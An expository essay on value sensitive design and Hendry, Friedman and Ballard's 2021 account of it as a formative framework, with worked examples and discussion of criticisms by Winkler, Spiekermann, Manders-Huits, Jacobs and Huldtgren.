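# Hendry, Friedman and Ballard's account of value sensitive design as a formative framework

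## Value sensitive design and the meaning of "formative framework"

Value sensitive design (VSD) is an approach to designing technology that takes account of human values throughout the process. Batya Friedman, now of the University of Washington, and several colleagues began developing it in the United States in the 1990s, at first for computer systems and later for technology of any sort. In 2021 Friedman and two other members of the university's Value Sensitive Design Lab published a short article describing VSD as a "formative" framework, meaning that it guides and limits designers' work but leaves them to decide what to do and in what order.

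### Origins and basic concepts

In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman and Hendry (2019) trace the approach to a 1992 paper by Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn on human agency and responsible computer system design. The name came from a 1996 magazine piece by Friedman. Personal computers, the Internet and the World Wide Web were then bringing computing from universities and large companies into ordinary homes. Several research communities already studied computing and values, including philosophers who worked on computer ethics and participatory designers who built democratic values into their practice. But according to Friedman and Hendry, none directly addressed the engineering question of how to design with human values in view. Friedman, Kahn and the computer scientist Alan Borning set up a lab in 1999 to work on it.

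The meaning of "value" has shifted a little in the VSD literature. In a 2006 chapter, *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning used the word for whatever a person or group considers important in life, including friendship, clean air and morning tea. Friedman and Hendry's later definition keeps the idea of what is important to people in their lives but adds "a focus on ethics and morality". Privacy, fairness and human dignity clearly fit the later definition, but it is doubtful that morning tea does.

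VSD is also distinctive in counting the values of indirect stakeholders, the people a technology affects although they do not use it, as well as those of direct stakeholders, who interact with it. One project in the 2006 chapter put a large display in a windowless office and showed live video of the plaza outside the building. The office worker is a direct stakeholder, and the people filmed crossing the plaza are indirect stakeholders, whose privacy is at issue as much as the worker's comfort.

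Designers who use VSD carry out three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, they work out who the stakeholders are, which values are involved and what those values mean. In an empirical investigation, they study the people concerned through interviews, surveys, experiments or observation. In a technical investigation, they either study how an existing system supports or hinders a value, or build a new system to support one.

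An early project on web browser cookies used all three. Cookies are small files that websites store through a browser to personalise pages, but they also let companies track people. In 1999 Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues began a three-year study of how a browser might obtain users' informed consent to cookies. They started with a conceptual investigation, using the Belmont Report, a statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects, and other literature to break informed consent into five criteria. To be informed, a user must be told the likely harms and benefits and understand what the site discloses. To consent, the user must act voluntarily, be competent to decide, and have a clear opportunity to accept or decline.

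In a technical investigation, the team then evaluated Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer against these criteria as the browsers changed from 1995 to 1999. The results were mixed. Cookies had become more visible and users had more options, but a newly installed browser still accepted every cookie without notifying the user, just as in 1995. So the researchers modified Mozilla, the open-source code behind Netscape Navigator, to add a sidebar that showed each new cookie as a coloured entry, red if it came from a third party. Empirical investigations during this work led them to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, to their original definition of informed consent, because users who face a stream of requests may stop paying attention and accept or decline by rote.

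The cookie project is modest evidence for VSD. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021), in *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop*, treat it as a proof of concept that answers sceptics who had claimed that nobody could build values explicitly into technical design. They list how to do such work well, and what effects it has, among the problems still to solve.

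### The article and its two aims

*Value sensitive design as a formative framework* (Hendry, Friedman and Ballard, 2021) appears on pages 39 to 44 of volume 23, issue 1 of *Ethics and Information Technology*. The issue concerns the next decade of value sensitive design. It grew out of a five-day workshop in November 2016 at the Lorentz Center in Leiden, in the Netherlands, which brought together 41 researchers and designers from Australia, Europe and North America. The issue has a lead article on the grand challenges, followed by sixteen short pieces that the editors call "nuggets", each meant to introduce a new idea, method or application. The article is short because it is one of these nuggets, the last in the group on theory.

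*Introduction to the special issue*, by the editors Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021), describes the article as presenting VSD as a "formative theory". The article itself uses "framework", and the difference matters because Hendry and colleagues count theory as only one part of VSD, alongside methods and practical skill. They accept that people may also see VSD as a methodology, a set of tools, a community or a field of research, but their claim is about VSD as a framework for design.

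Hendry, Friedman and Ballard give two reasons for asking what kind of framework VSD is. They want to clarify how other people can take it up, adapt it to their own purposes and extend it. They also want to begin a critical vocabulary for comparing approaches to technology, human values and design. Friedman and Hendry, who helped to edit the issue, are two of VSD's principal developers, so the article is good evidence of what they intend. It does not study whether designers elsewhere use VSD in the same spirit.

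### Three kinds of framework

Hendry and colleagues define a formative framework as one that "bounds and guides design processes". It prompts designers to notice the aspects of a situation that are relevant to values and to pursue certain kinds of work, but lets them decide the sequence of actions. A prescriptive framework sets out steps for framing and solving a design problem; their example is IEEE P7000, an engineering standard then in draft. A descriptive framework records how design processes unfold and what practices and skills the participants bring to them.

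Suppose a small clinic wants its patients to book appointments online. A prescriptive framework would require the design team to list the users, interview ten of them, rank the values they mention, and turn the highest-ranked into requirements before writing any code. A manager could check afterwards that the team had completed every step.

A researcher working on a descriptive framework would give the team no instructions. They might sit with the designers for some months and notice, for example, that nobody talked about privacy until one designer booked a test appointment and saw the reason for the visit appear on a locked phone. The researcher could use many such observations to explain what makes designers think about values.

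With VSD, the team would know that it had to consider the receptionists and patients who use the system, and also people who never touch it, such as the daughter who drives her father to the clinic. It would also know to ask what each of them stands to gain or lose. The team would decide whether to begin with interviews, a paper mock-up or an analysis of what fair access to a doctor means. A team at a clinic with many elderly patients might start from the worry that online users will take all the morning appointments before anyone who phones can get one, while a team at a student clinic might start from confidentiality. Both would be working within the framework, but a team that studied only the patients who book online would not be, even if it interviewed them carefully.

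Published VSD projects differ in their order of work. The cookie researchers started with concepts, moved to technology and then to trials, and returned to their concepts. Friedman and Hendry also report a project by Mok and Hyysalo on whether to put solar panels on the roof of a heritage building in Finland. The researchers identified the values at stake, then moved on to architectural reviews and interviews with architects before placing prototypes on the roof. Friedman and Hendry present both projects as good examples of VSD, and decline to prescribe a design sequence or say which ethical theory a designer should hold.

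### Shilton's value levers

The article's example of a descriptive framework is the "value levers" (Shilton's term is "values levers") of Katie Shilton, an information researcher at the University of Maryland. Shilton (2015), in *That's Not An Architecture Problem!*, defines them as work practices that open ethical discussions during design and encourage a team to treat ethics as part of its job. Shilton identified these practices through participant observation of engineers from 2008 to 2011 at a University of California laboratory that wrote software for collecting personal data through mobile phones. Shilton recorded more than 200 hours of field notes and interviewed thirty members of the team.

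One lever was routinely testing prototypes inside the laboratory. Engineers who had to share their own locations and their eating and sleeping habits could imagine what a stranger might infer from them, which helped the group agree on privacy as a design principle. Another lever was working in mixed teams, where statisticians started arguments about which data were worth collecting that led to questions of equity. Shilton then spent three years with a project to redesign the Internet's underlying architecture, and both practices worked as levers there too. When staff put webcams in their own office, they realised that a network that copies data indiscriminately across servers could also spread the pictures.

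These findings fit the article's definition of a descriptive framework, since they report what designers did and what resulted. But Shilton also recommends, at the end of the dissertation *Building Values into the Design of Pervasive Mobile Technologies*, that laboratories organise themselves to encourage values levers, and in the 2015 paper urges researchers to engage developers in ethical reflection. The article's labels therefore sort frameworks by their main purpose, and a single body of research can serve more than one purpose.

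Hendry and colleagues allow for this in a footnote, where they write that each of the three kinds is valuable on its own terms and that the kinds may complement one another. Descriptive studies of designers using VSD, for example, could reveal misunderstandings, inventive adaptations, and opportunities for new theory and methods. In the clinic's case, the researcher who saw the reminder on the locked phone might give VSD's developers a reason to recommend that designers test a system on themselves.

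### Where "formative" comes from

The article credits the term to the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1997) and to Kim Vicente's 1999 book on cognitive work analysis, a method for studying complex work before designing tools for it. Designers also use "formative" in a different sense in "formative evaluation", which means testing a product while it is still under development. Rasmussen distinguished three kinds of model. Normative models prescribe how a system should behave, descriptive models describe how it actually behaves, and formative models specify the requirements that must hold for it to be able to behave in a new, desired way. In research on engineering design, organisational behaviour, decision making and human error, Rasmussen found that normative models came first in each field, descriptive models replaced them, and formative models had only just appeared.

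Vicente used these categories to group techniques for studying people's work. He classed task analysis, which breaks a job down into the actions it requires, as normative. He thought some form of it was indispensable but not enough for complex systems, where workers meet situations that no designer foresaw and a fixed list of actions may no longer apply. A formative analysis identifies the features of the workplace and the workers that limit how the job can reasonably be done, without specifying a sequence of actions.

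At the clinic, Vicente would study the receptionist's work. A normative model would be a script for taking the patient's name, offering the next free appointment and confirming it. A descriptive model might show that experienced receptionists ignore the script and quietly hold back two appointments each morning for emergencies. A formative model would consist of the conditions that any good way of working has to meet, for instance that a doctor sees one patient at a time and that urgent cases get an appointment the same day. A designer could then build a booking screen that supports many ways of meeting those conditions, including some that nobody has tried yet.

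Hendry and colleagues applied these categories to frameworks that guide designers, rather than to models of work. Vicente's models describe other people's work for designers to use, but in the 2021 article the work is designing itself. They cite both predecessors beside the word "formative" without discussing the change. Its rationale is clear, though, because they describe the situations designers face as complex and uncertain, and Vicente had favoured formative analysis for that kind of work.

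Hendry, Friedman and Ballard also replace "normative" with "prescriptive". They say VSD has "a normative quality", because it sets out what designers ought to attend to, and under Rasmussen's labels that phrase would seem to put VSD in the wrong category. Their wording allows for a framework that includes firm views about what matters but prescribes no steps. They also drop Rasmussen's ordering of the three kinds as successive generations, and treat them as potentially complementary.

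The bounds also come from a different source. Vicente's analyst looks for constraints in the workplace, such as the number of doctors at the clinic, which another analyst can check. VSD's bounds rest partly on moral conviction, since observing designers at work could not establish that they owe consideration to the daughter who drives her father to his appointment. Calling VSD formative describes how it guides designers, but its defenders must argue separately, on ethical grounds, that it guides them toward the right concerns.

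## The article's model of design knowledge and its argument

To explain how VSD can guide designers without giving them steps to follow, Hendry and colleagues set out a model of the knowledge that designers use. The model divides this knowledge into three types: "know-about" (theory), "know-how" (practice) and "know-that" (the translation connecting them). Within these types they name six elements, all illustrated with one example, the treatment of stakeholders.

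### The six elements

Theory consists of theoretical constructs, which are carefully defined ideas or propositions for thinking about design situations. VSD's developers draw them mainly from philosophy, social science and technical literature, and partly from practical experience. In the running example, the construct is that technology affects both direct and indirect stakeholders. This applies to a clinic's booking system as much as to a wind farm, but it doesn't specify what a designer should do.

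Translation starts with a theory-to-practice commitment, a statement of what designers must attend to. Hendry and colleagues use the construct about stakeholders to derive the commitment that the interests of direct and indirect stakeholders "must be addressed". At the clinic, the designers would have to accept that the daughter who drives her father to his appointments has a legitimate claim on their attention, and they would have to ask how online booking might help or harm her. They could interview her or think through her week. Hendry and colleagues compare such a commitment to a grammar, which represents a language but none of its particular sentences, and to a social policy with a stated goal but no stipulated means.

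Practice has three elements. A toolkit is a set of materials, such as the stakeholder cards in the Envisioning Cards, a VSD deck that prompts designers to think about values and wider effects. A method is a focused activity, such as a stakeholder analysis. A heuristic is advice on choosing and ordering activities. The article's examples are conducting a stakeholder analysis early and, when resources are short, deciding which stakeholders to emphasise and which to set aside.

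One of the methods in the article is stakeholder tokens, which *Stakeholder Tokens* (Yoo, 2018) presents in five steps. Researchers select participants, then gather 10 to 20 small objects, such as wooden peg dolls. The participants write a label for everyone they think relevant, attach the labels to these tokens, arrange them on a large sheet of paper, and draw the relationships between them. In 2016 Yoo tried the method with 27 health workers and volunteers in Washington State who had experience of end-of-life counselling. The subject was medical aid-in-dying, in which a doctor prescribes a lethal dose that a terminally ill patient may choose to take. The participants named, among others, medical examiners and morticians, whom an analysis centred on doctors and patients could easily miss.

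The sixth element, the practice-to-theory commitment, also belongs to translation, but in the opposite direction. It is a finding from design work that gives reason to refine, extend or add to a construct. Most findings give no such reason. For example, if the clinic's designers discover that their system affects the pharmacist next door, they have found another indirect stakeholder, which the existing construct already covers.

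Identity is the article's example of something the construct did not cover. The construct sorted people by role, and any two patients who book online have the same role. But suppose one is a transgender patient whose medical record still carries a former name, and the system displays that name on a waiting-room screen. The display could harm this patient and not the other, and designers who looked only at roles would have no reason to expect the harm. Findings of this kind support widening the construct to include individual and community identity. Hendry and colleagues want changes to theory to be narrow and judicious, to keep the foundation intact.

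Hendry, Friedman and Ballard define practice-to-theory commitments as empirical accounts from practice, yet for identity they point to public discussion of systemic racism in the United States and to new laws, policies and social norms, and name no design project. Yoo offers a better documented case. Participants in the aid-in-dying study often sorted stakeholders into core and peripheral instead of direct and indirect, placing the core ones in the middle of the sheet. The daughter at the clinic is an indirect stakeholder, but if her father cannot travel without her, she is also a core one. Hendry and colleagues cite Yoo's paper for the method but do not mention this finding, which would have shown how practice can inform theory.

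### The argument and its claimed benefits

According to Hendry and colleagues, designers who use a method or toolkit well are "faithful" to the theory-to-practice commitments. By this they mean that designers engage critically with a commitment, not that they show "easily recognized conformance". Faithful designers work out what the commitment means in their situation and how to use it, and they may conclude that they should not use it. For example, a team correcting a spelling mistake on the receptionists' screen might ask who else the change could affect, find nobody, and not consider stakeholders any further.

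The article does not number its premises, but the argument runs as follows:

1. VSD's commitments state what designers must attend to, and leave open how they do it.
2. Designers choose methods, toolkits and heuristics to suit the situation, and several different ones may serve the same commitment.
3. VSD fixes no order of steps.
4. A framework with these features is formative.

It follows that VSD is formative. Since the fourth premise is a definition, anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute one of the other premises. VSD contrasts with a standard such as IEEE P7000, which Hendry, Friedman and Ballard describe as placing specific ethical methods inside a waterfall model, a plan for software development in which each phase follows the last.

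Hendry, Friedman and Ballard claim two benefits for the formative structure. First, designers can appropriate VSD creatively in any field, because it doesn't specify inputs and outputs for each step. Second, designers can respond to values in the full complexity of a project and look for a good overall solution instead of a perfect one. Hendry et al. add that this flexibility brings extra responsibility. According to the Value Sensitive Design Lab's *About VSD*, designers have used the Envisioning Cards to explore how mobile phones could help keep homeless young people safe in the United States, and to help design national health care systems in East Africa. It is hard to say whether the formative structure explains this wide range of uses, since a popular set of cards might spread for other reasons.

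The other benefit is that VSD can change without losing its integrity, because its theory is separate from its translation. Designers can derive a new commitment from an existing construct, or write one for a single project, without changing the theory. This argument is convincing, though limited. If the clinic's designers commit to ensuring that nobody waits longer for an appointment because they phoned, VSD's account of stakeholders stays the same.

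But Hendry and colleagues make the same claim for changes to the constructs themselves, and there the separation does little to keep the framework stable. For example, they say that discussions of the moral standing of wolves, rivers and mountains lead to the idea of non-human stakeholders. Adopting that idea could change what every commitment about stakeholders requires. Stability would then have to depend on their advice to revise theory judiciously, and they do not say who is to judge. A standards body can also revise a prescriptive standard carefully, so openness to revision does not by itself favour a formative framework.

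### Where guidance becomes prescription

Hendry and colleagues do not test their premises, and some of their wording is hard to reconcile with them. The phrase "must be addressed" is an order, and their table defines theory-to-practice commitments as statements that translate constructs into "project steps or design processes". Yet in the accompanying text they deny that the commitments prescribe procedures or checklists.

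The word "must" is only a small problem, since a formative framework can be firm about what matters. "Project steps" is a bigger one. Perhaps Hendry, Friedman and Ballard mean that designers start with a commitment and work out the steps themselves, but a commitment can also become more specific by degrees. The clinic's team might start with "address the interests of people who do not use the system" and add "by listing the likely harms and benefits to each group". If it then added "before choosing a design" and "using stakeholder tokens", it would have written a procedure. The article gives no rule for when guidance becomes prescription, and its stakeholder commitment already includes a task, the analysis of potential harms and benefits.

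Some elements of VSD are plainly procedural. A team that chooses stakeholder tokens commits to Yoo's five steps, even though Yoo leaves several of the prompts to the facilitator's discretion. The team's freedom is in choosing that method over another. The heuristic about early stakeholder analysis concerns the order of work, but Hendry, Friedman and Ballard describe it as "often useful". VSD therefore differs from P7000 mainly in how much it leaves open, and the difference is large enough to deserve a name.

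A separate difficulty is that the heuristic about setting some stakeholders aside seems to contradict the commitment. If designers must address everyone's interests, a shortage of time does not excuse them. The two are compatible only if "addressed" means something like "considered", so that a team may think about a group and then decide to do no more for it. In *Know-about, know-that, know-how*, a doctoral dissertation that extends the model beyond VSD, Ballard (2023) uses that weaker wording in one passage, writing that stakeholder concerns "must be considered".

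### What would count as departing from VSD

The weaker wording and the idea that faithful designers may decline to use a commitment both make it harder to say what VSD excludes. A clinic team that never thought about the daughter has departed from VSD, but a team that built the same system after concluding that online booking would make no difference to her has been faithful. It is harder to classify a team that thinks hard about her and decides that a clinic owes consideration only to its patients. That team has engaged critically with the commitment, which the article calls for, but has rejected the moral view behind it.

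The Value Sensitive Design Lab holds that practising VSD "requires a commitment to the theoretical constructs", together with skilful use and adaptation of method. The difficult team could still meet this requirement. The construct is only that technology affects indirect stakeholders, so the team can agree that booking affects the daughter while denying any obligation to her.

The argument's problems start at the translation step, because the fact that a technology affects people does not imply that designers must address those people's interests. Burglar alarms affect burglars, but few people would conclude that alarm makers must look after burglars' interests. The step depends on the moral conviction behind VSD's bounds, that designers owe consideration to the people their work affects. Hendry and colleagues call the step "translation", which suggests that the commitment only restates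 the construct in more practical words, but it also adds a moral claim. Ballard takes a similar step with privacy, from the observation that people manage their personal information differently in different contexts to the commitment that designers must enable them to manage it effectively.

If the added moral claim were explicit, the boundary would be clearer. A team could decline to use a commitment because it did not apply to the team's situation, but not because the team thought indirect stakeholders did not matter. Still, an outsider could not tell from the finished system or a list of methods whether the designers had been faithful to the framework. The designers would have to explain their reasons, and the article includes no requirement to record them.

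The constructs are also open to revision. A designer who rejects one may be leaving VSD or may have found a reason to improve it, and the article offers no way to tell which at the time.

### How much one example can demonstrate

Hendry and colleagues call the model a "working expository sketch", but they also write that they have "demonstrated" that VSD is formative. The stakeholder example shows that a construct, a commitment and several methods can fit together as Hendry and colleagues describe, but it is weaker evidence that the rest of VSD has the same structure. In their conclusion, they ask which commitments VSD projects regularly use, even if only implicitly, and how designers develop them. These are good questions, but the first premise is a claim about VSD's commitments in general, which is hard to assess without a list of them.

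Some other constructs on the Value Sensitive Design Lab's list would probably work like the stakeholder construct. One distinguishes between designers' own values, stakeholders' values and the values a technology explicitly supports, and it would be easy to derive a commitment that designers must keep the three apart. Another is that designers carry out conceptual, technical and empirical investigations in an integrated and iterative way. That is already a statement about how to work, so it is unclear what remains to translate.

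It also affects the third premise. Suppose the clinic's team finished its conceptual work, then its interviews, then its software, and never returned to an earlier stage. It would not be working iteratively, so VSD rules out at least this order of work. The premise should be corrected slightly to say that VSD prescribes no particular sequence but does exclude some. The conclusion still holds, because a formative framework is supposed to set bounds, and these can apply to the order of work as well as to its subject.

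### Ryle on knowing how and knowing that

The article cites the philosopher Gilbert Ryle for the terms "know-that" and "know-how". In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, a presidential address to the Aristotelian Society, Ryle (1945) distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do things. He argued against the view that people act intelligently only when they first consider some truth or rule and then apply it. He observed that a chess player might learn every rule and tactical maxim from a clever opponent, recite them all correctly, and still play stupidly. Another maxim about when to use the others would not help, because the player would have to apply that one intelligently too, and so on without end.

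The article's theory is also know-that by this distinction, since a designer can know that technology affects indirect stakeholders. The commitments fit the label less well. Ryle pointed out that rules for doing things tend to be imperatives, which are neither true nor false. "Address the interests of indirect stakeholders" is an imperative, even if Hendry, Friedman and Ballard phrase it as a declarative sentence.

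Another reading suits the article better. Julia Tanney argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* that Ryle used both expressions as technical terms, and that "knowledge-that" meant considering rules, such as recipes, to guide one's actions. Designers might well consider a VSD commitment in that way. But Ryle's lecture has no third category for "know-about", so readers will do best to take the article's three labels as its own.

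The article's use of "know-how" is further from Ryle's meaning. For Ryle, people show that they know how to do something by doing it well, and citing Mrs Beeton's recipes does not make anyone a good chef. Hendry and colleagues count cards, methods and pieces of advice as know-how, yet a designer could memorise Yoo's five steps and still run a session in which one doctor does all the talking. Hendry and colleagues partly allow for this, writing that the three practical elements represent only "some aspects of skillful practice" and that experience, artistry and wisdom run through the whole model.

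Ryle's argument also bears on the idea of translation. He denied that people need a "go-between" to carry theory into practice, since the go-between would have to do its work intelligently and would then need a go-between of its own. A layer of commitments between theory and practice looks rather like what he rejected. If Hendry, Friedman and Ballard meant the commitments to explain how designers act on theory, the regress would apply, because a designer can apply a commitment as stupidly as the chess player applied the maxims. They avoid the regress by leaving application to the designer's skill and by treating faithfulness as critical engagement, which people can also do well or badly. But then the skill connects theory to practice, and the commitments explain less than their place in the middle of the model suggests.

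Philosophers still dispute Ryle's regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reports Carl Ginet's reply that someone leaving a room can use the knowledge that turning the knob opens the door without stopping to think about it. If people can use knowledge automatically, the regress may never begin. Some philosophers now hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. They must explain why a person who watches a swimmer, and learns that this is a way to swim, may still drown. Many answer that a swimmer must grasp the same truth in a distinctively practical way. The article's first premise requires only that a designer can know what to attend to without knowing how to do it, and both sides can accept that.

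Ryle's account of where rules come from is harder to reconcile with the model. "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed," he wrote, meaning that people must act intelligently before anyone can state the principles they follow. He thought stated rules were useful mainly for teaching people who are still learning how to act. Hendry and colleagues put theory at the bottom of their table, as the foundation for practice. However, they also let practice revise theory, and they say that heuristics arise largely from reflection on skilful work.

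Ballard later came close to the same view, writing that skilled designers can move between theory and practice without making the translation explicit, whereas non-experts have trouble applying a theory without an explicit one. Explicit translation is also not always necessary. Hallnäs and Redström developed the theory of "slow technology", which includes designing for presence instead of use, at the same time as their methods for designing it, and each informed the other with no separate translation step. The model is therefore more plausible as an aid for people learning VSD, a use the 2021 article also suggests, than as a description of how experienced designers think.

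## Criticisms of value sensitive design and what the formative account says to them

*Value sensitive design as a formative framework* names no critic of VSD and has no section replying to criticism. Hendry and colleagues cite a chapter by Janet Davis and Lisa Nathan on VSD's "applications, adaptations, and critiques", but only as an authoritative account of the approach. In their 2019 book, Friedman and Hendry do list several critical papers, which they take as a sign of VSD's maturity. They also had the chance to hear some of the critics in person, since Noëmi Manders-Huits, Naomi Jacobs, Alina Huldtgren, Till Winkler and Sarah Spiekermann, whose criticisms follow, all attended the 2016 workshop in Leiden that led to the special issue.

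The criticisms that bear most directly on the formative account are that VSD gives designers too little procedure and that it has no ethical theory for telling moral values from preferences. The article contains a short answer to the first criticism but none to the second, which Friedman and Hendry address in the book. Beyond that, readers have to work out for themselves what the formative account implies.

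### Too little procedure

Winkler and Spiekermann (2018) argue in *Twenty years of value sensitive design* that people new to VSD get too little guidance on how to carry out its tasks. They worry especially about identifying stakeholders, because a team without a good method may accidentally leave out some people and their values. They also want researchers to describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them.

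Spiekermann, an information systems researcher in Vienna, proposes an alternative called value-based engineering. A team asks the people affected by a system three kinds of question, taken from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics. At the clinic, the team would ask what benefits and harms would follow if online booking became universal, what character traits online booking might encourage in patients and staff, and which of their personal principles it might violate. The team then ranks the resulting values, derives requirements from them, and records which value each requirement serves. If a patient later asked why the system holds back some appointments for people who phone, the clinic could look up the reason. The article's version of VSD would not require the clinic to record it.

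Spiekermann's work shaped IEEE 7000, the article's example of a prescriptive framework. IEEE published the finished standard in September 2021, some months after the article appeared. Its processes cover exploring a system's context, eliciting and ranking ethical values, defining ethical requirements, designing to reduce ethical risk, and keeping all this transparent. According to its abstract, organisations can apply it with "their own life cycle models", so a company that builds software in short, repeated cycles can use it. The article's description of the draft as a waterfall model therefore does not fit the published version. The standard is still prescriptive in the article's sense, because it specifies tasks and the results they should produce. But it leaves more of the schedule to the organisation than the article suggests, so it differs from VSD more in requiring certain tasks than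 in fixing the order of development.

VSD's developers have also described the standard in two different ways. In 2019 Friedman and Hendry cited the draft as evidence that industry was adopting their approach, and wrote that engineers had placed VSD "at the center" of the draft. They presented Spiekermann's earlier step-by-step model as one legitimate way to add prescriptions to VSD. Two years later, Hendry, Friedman and Ballard used the same draft as an example of what VSD is not. Both descriptions can be true if a standard requires methods that VSD only makes available, but then a prescriptive process is one possible use of VSD as well as an alternative to it.

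Hendry and colleagues answer the complaint in the article's last paragraph. They argue that an approach can be too specific, prescribing actions that ignore the particulars of a situation and so leading to designs that do "more harm than good". A clinic required to interview ten users of its website, for example, might do so and never hear from the patients who can only phone. They also concede that an approach can be too open, leaving designers without enough practical guidance on which knowledge to apply, when, and how. VSD, they write, "has long sought" a balance between the two. This describes what its developers want, and they offer no evidence of how close they have come to achieving it.

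### What reviews of VSD projects have found

Winkler and Spiekermann looked for such evidence in the academic literature from 1996 to 2016. They found 113 papers that carried out some VSD investigation or contributed to its methods. Of these, 63 only analysed values, and 17 developed a technology using conceptual, empirical and technical investigations together. Four of the 17 projects reported going back and forth between investigations. Three described a specific or repeatable way of identifying stakeholders. Seven recognised that values might conflict, but only one had a structured method for dealing with this. It used value dams and flows, in which designers avoid features that even a few stakeholders strongly oppose and favour those that many like.

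In the most recent review, *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, Cociancig and Heuer (2026) searched a large database for abstracts containing "value sensitive design" and narrowed 474 results to 37 studies that applied VSD to artificial intelligence (AI) without altering it. Thirty-four included a conceptual investigation and 21 included all three kinds, but only one reported any iteration. The studies' researchers rarely explained how they identified stakeholders or turned values into technical requirements. In two studies, their accounts suggested that they had been unsure where to start.

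The reviews differ on whether VSD researchers neglect technical investigations. Gerdes and Frandsen reviewed almost three decades of VSD research and concluded in 2023 that researchers often did. Cociancig and Heuer did not find the same neglect in the AI studies, although they thought much of the technical work was vague. The findings may differ partly because Cociancig and Heuer excluded every study that had modified VSD or combined it with another method.

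These counts measure what researchers wrote down, which may differ from what they did. The order of work is hard to recover from a publication. Winkler and Spiekermann record the cookie project as moving from concepts to empirical work and then to technology, but Conwill, Levis and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for the Common Good*, reverse the last two steps. A short conference paper may also leave out the weeks a team spent revisiting its definitions.

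Still, one report of iteration in 37 studies is very low, and it matters because iteration is one of VSD's own constructs. Hendry and colleagues write that VSD "places a distinctive shaping influence on designers", and the reviews suggest that this influence is weak as far as iteration goes. The low figure does not count against their claim that VSD is formative, because that claim concerns what the framework lays down rather than what designers do, and a bound can exist even if designers ignore it.

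The influence looks much stronger on the choice of starting point. VSD does not require a team to begin with a conceptual investigation, yet 16 of Winkler and Spiekermann's 17 projects did. The article's heuristic about early stakeholder analysis may reflect this habit or have encouraged it. Academic convention probably contributes too, since researchers tend to read before they build. Either way, the heuristic is a direct answer to researchers who do not know where to begin. Cociancig and Heuer do not cite the article but give much the same advice. They recommend starting with concepts and suggest tools such as Yoo's stakeholder tokens.

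The formative account offers less help with turning values into requirements. The article's "translation" goes from theory to commitments, and its heuristics do not cover the later step from a value such as fairness to a feature of a booking system. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel has proposed a values hierarchy for this step, in which designers turn a value into a norm and then the norm into requirements. The clinic's team might go from fairness to the norm that nobody should wait longer because they phoned, and from there to a rule that keeps half of each morning's appointments off the website. Another team could choose a different norm or rule, so the hierarchy still requires judgement, but it makes that judgement visible. VSD could adopt the hierarchy as a method without becoming prescriptive, since teams would remain free to use another.

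Neither Winkler and Spiekermann nor Cociancig and Heuer compared VSD teams with teams that followed a fixed procedure. Their findings show where designers struggle and support the article's concession that too much openness is a problem. But only a comparison of similar projects under both approaches could show whether a standard such as IEEE 7000 would have led to more iteration or better technology.

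### Moral values and preferences

Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that VSD has no method for distinguishing "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes, and whims". Suppose some of the clinic's long-standing patients say it is important to them that regulars can book before newcomers. They may be expressing a moral value, such as loyalty between doctor and patient, or want shorter waits for themselves. VSD's definition of values focuses on ethics and morality, so the designers are meant to look for the moral part, but the definition gives them no way to recognise it or to decide what to do if newcomers object.

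Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, develop the criticism in three ways. Designers who do not state their own moral assumptions may claim more impartiality than they have. Designers who take moral direction from what stakeholders value commit the naturalistic fallacy, inferring what people ought to value from what they do value. When values conflict, designers have no principled way to justify prioritizing one over another.

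Their solution is for designers to add a mid-level ethical theory. They think grand principles, such as maximising utility, are too abstract to settle particular cases, while reasoning only from case to case hides the principle that connects them. A mid-level theory consists of a few principles that people with different philosophical starting points can share. One example is Beauchamp and Childress's theory of biomedical ethics, whose principles include justice and respect for autonomy. Designers make such a principle specific by working out who must do what, when and for whom. At the clinic, a principle of justice might become the rule that medical need comes before length of membership. The regulars' wish would then count only where continuity of care made a medical difference.

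Jacobs and Huldtgren admit that people may specify and balance the same principles differently. A further difficulty is that they let designers choose the theory, so a team that wanted to favour the regulars could look for one that gives more weight to loyalty. The team would have to name the theory and defend it openly, which is a real gain, but the problem of justification would have moved from the choice between values to the choice between theories.

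The criticism was available to Hendry and colleagues when they wrote. Jacobs and Huldtgren's paper had been online since July 2018, and it appears in the same journal issue (pages 23 to 26), shortly before the article by Hendry and colleagues. The article does not respond to the criticism directly. Its closest response is the remark about VSD's "normative quality", which leaves open how designers should settle a conflict.

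Friedman and Hendry respond in the book that moral philosophers have disagreed for centuries and are unlikely to agree soon, while technology keeps changing, so VSD has to help designers make progress in the meantime. Leaving the ethical theory open also makes VSD adaptable, because a project can adopt its own, as Aimee van Wynsberghe did when she used care ethics to design robots for health care. Friedman and Hendry now decline to say definitively whether some values are universal. Jacobs and Huldtgren aimed part of their criticism at an earlier version of VSD that treated some values as universal, so that part is now weaker.

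The rest of the criticism remains, because the clinic's team still has to decide about the regulars and needs a reason it can give the newcomers. Disagreement among philosophers explains only why VSD's developers did not choose a theory for everyone. In the lead article of the special issue, Friedman and colleagues themselves include "framing and prioritizing values" among VSD's eight grand challenges.

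Calling VSD formative does not fill the gap either. The label concerns the sequence of work, whereas Manders-Huits asks how designers can justify their moral judgements. A framework could prescribe no steps and still commit its users to one ethical theory, or it could prescribe every step and draw on several, as value-based engineering does. The formative account therefore explains why VSD has no fixed procedure, but not why it has no ethical theory.

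The account leaves room for a solution, however. VSD could add a theory-to-practice commitment that designers must state and defend the moral principles by which they rank values. This would be formative by the article's definition, because it would specify what needs attention without dictating which principles to use or when to discuss them. It would also give Jacobs and Huldtgren most of what they want, since they too leave the choice of theory to designers. The remaining disagreement is then fairly small, and concerns whether to require an ethical theory, as the critics would, or only permit one, as Friedman and Hendry do.

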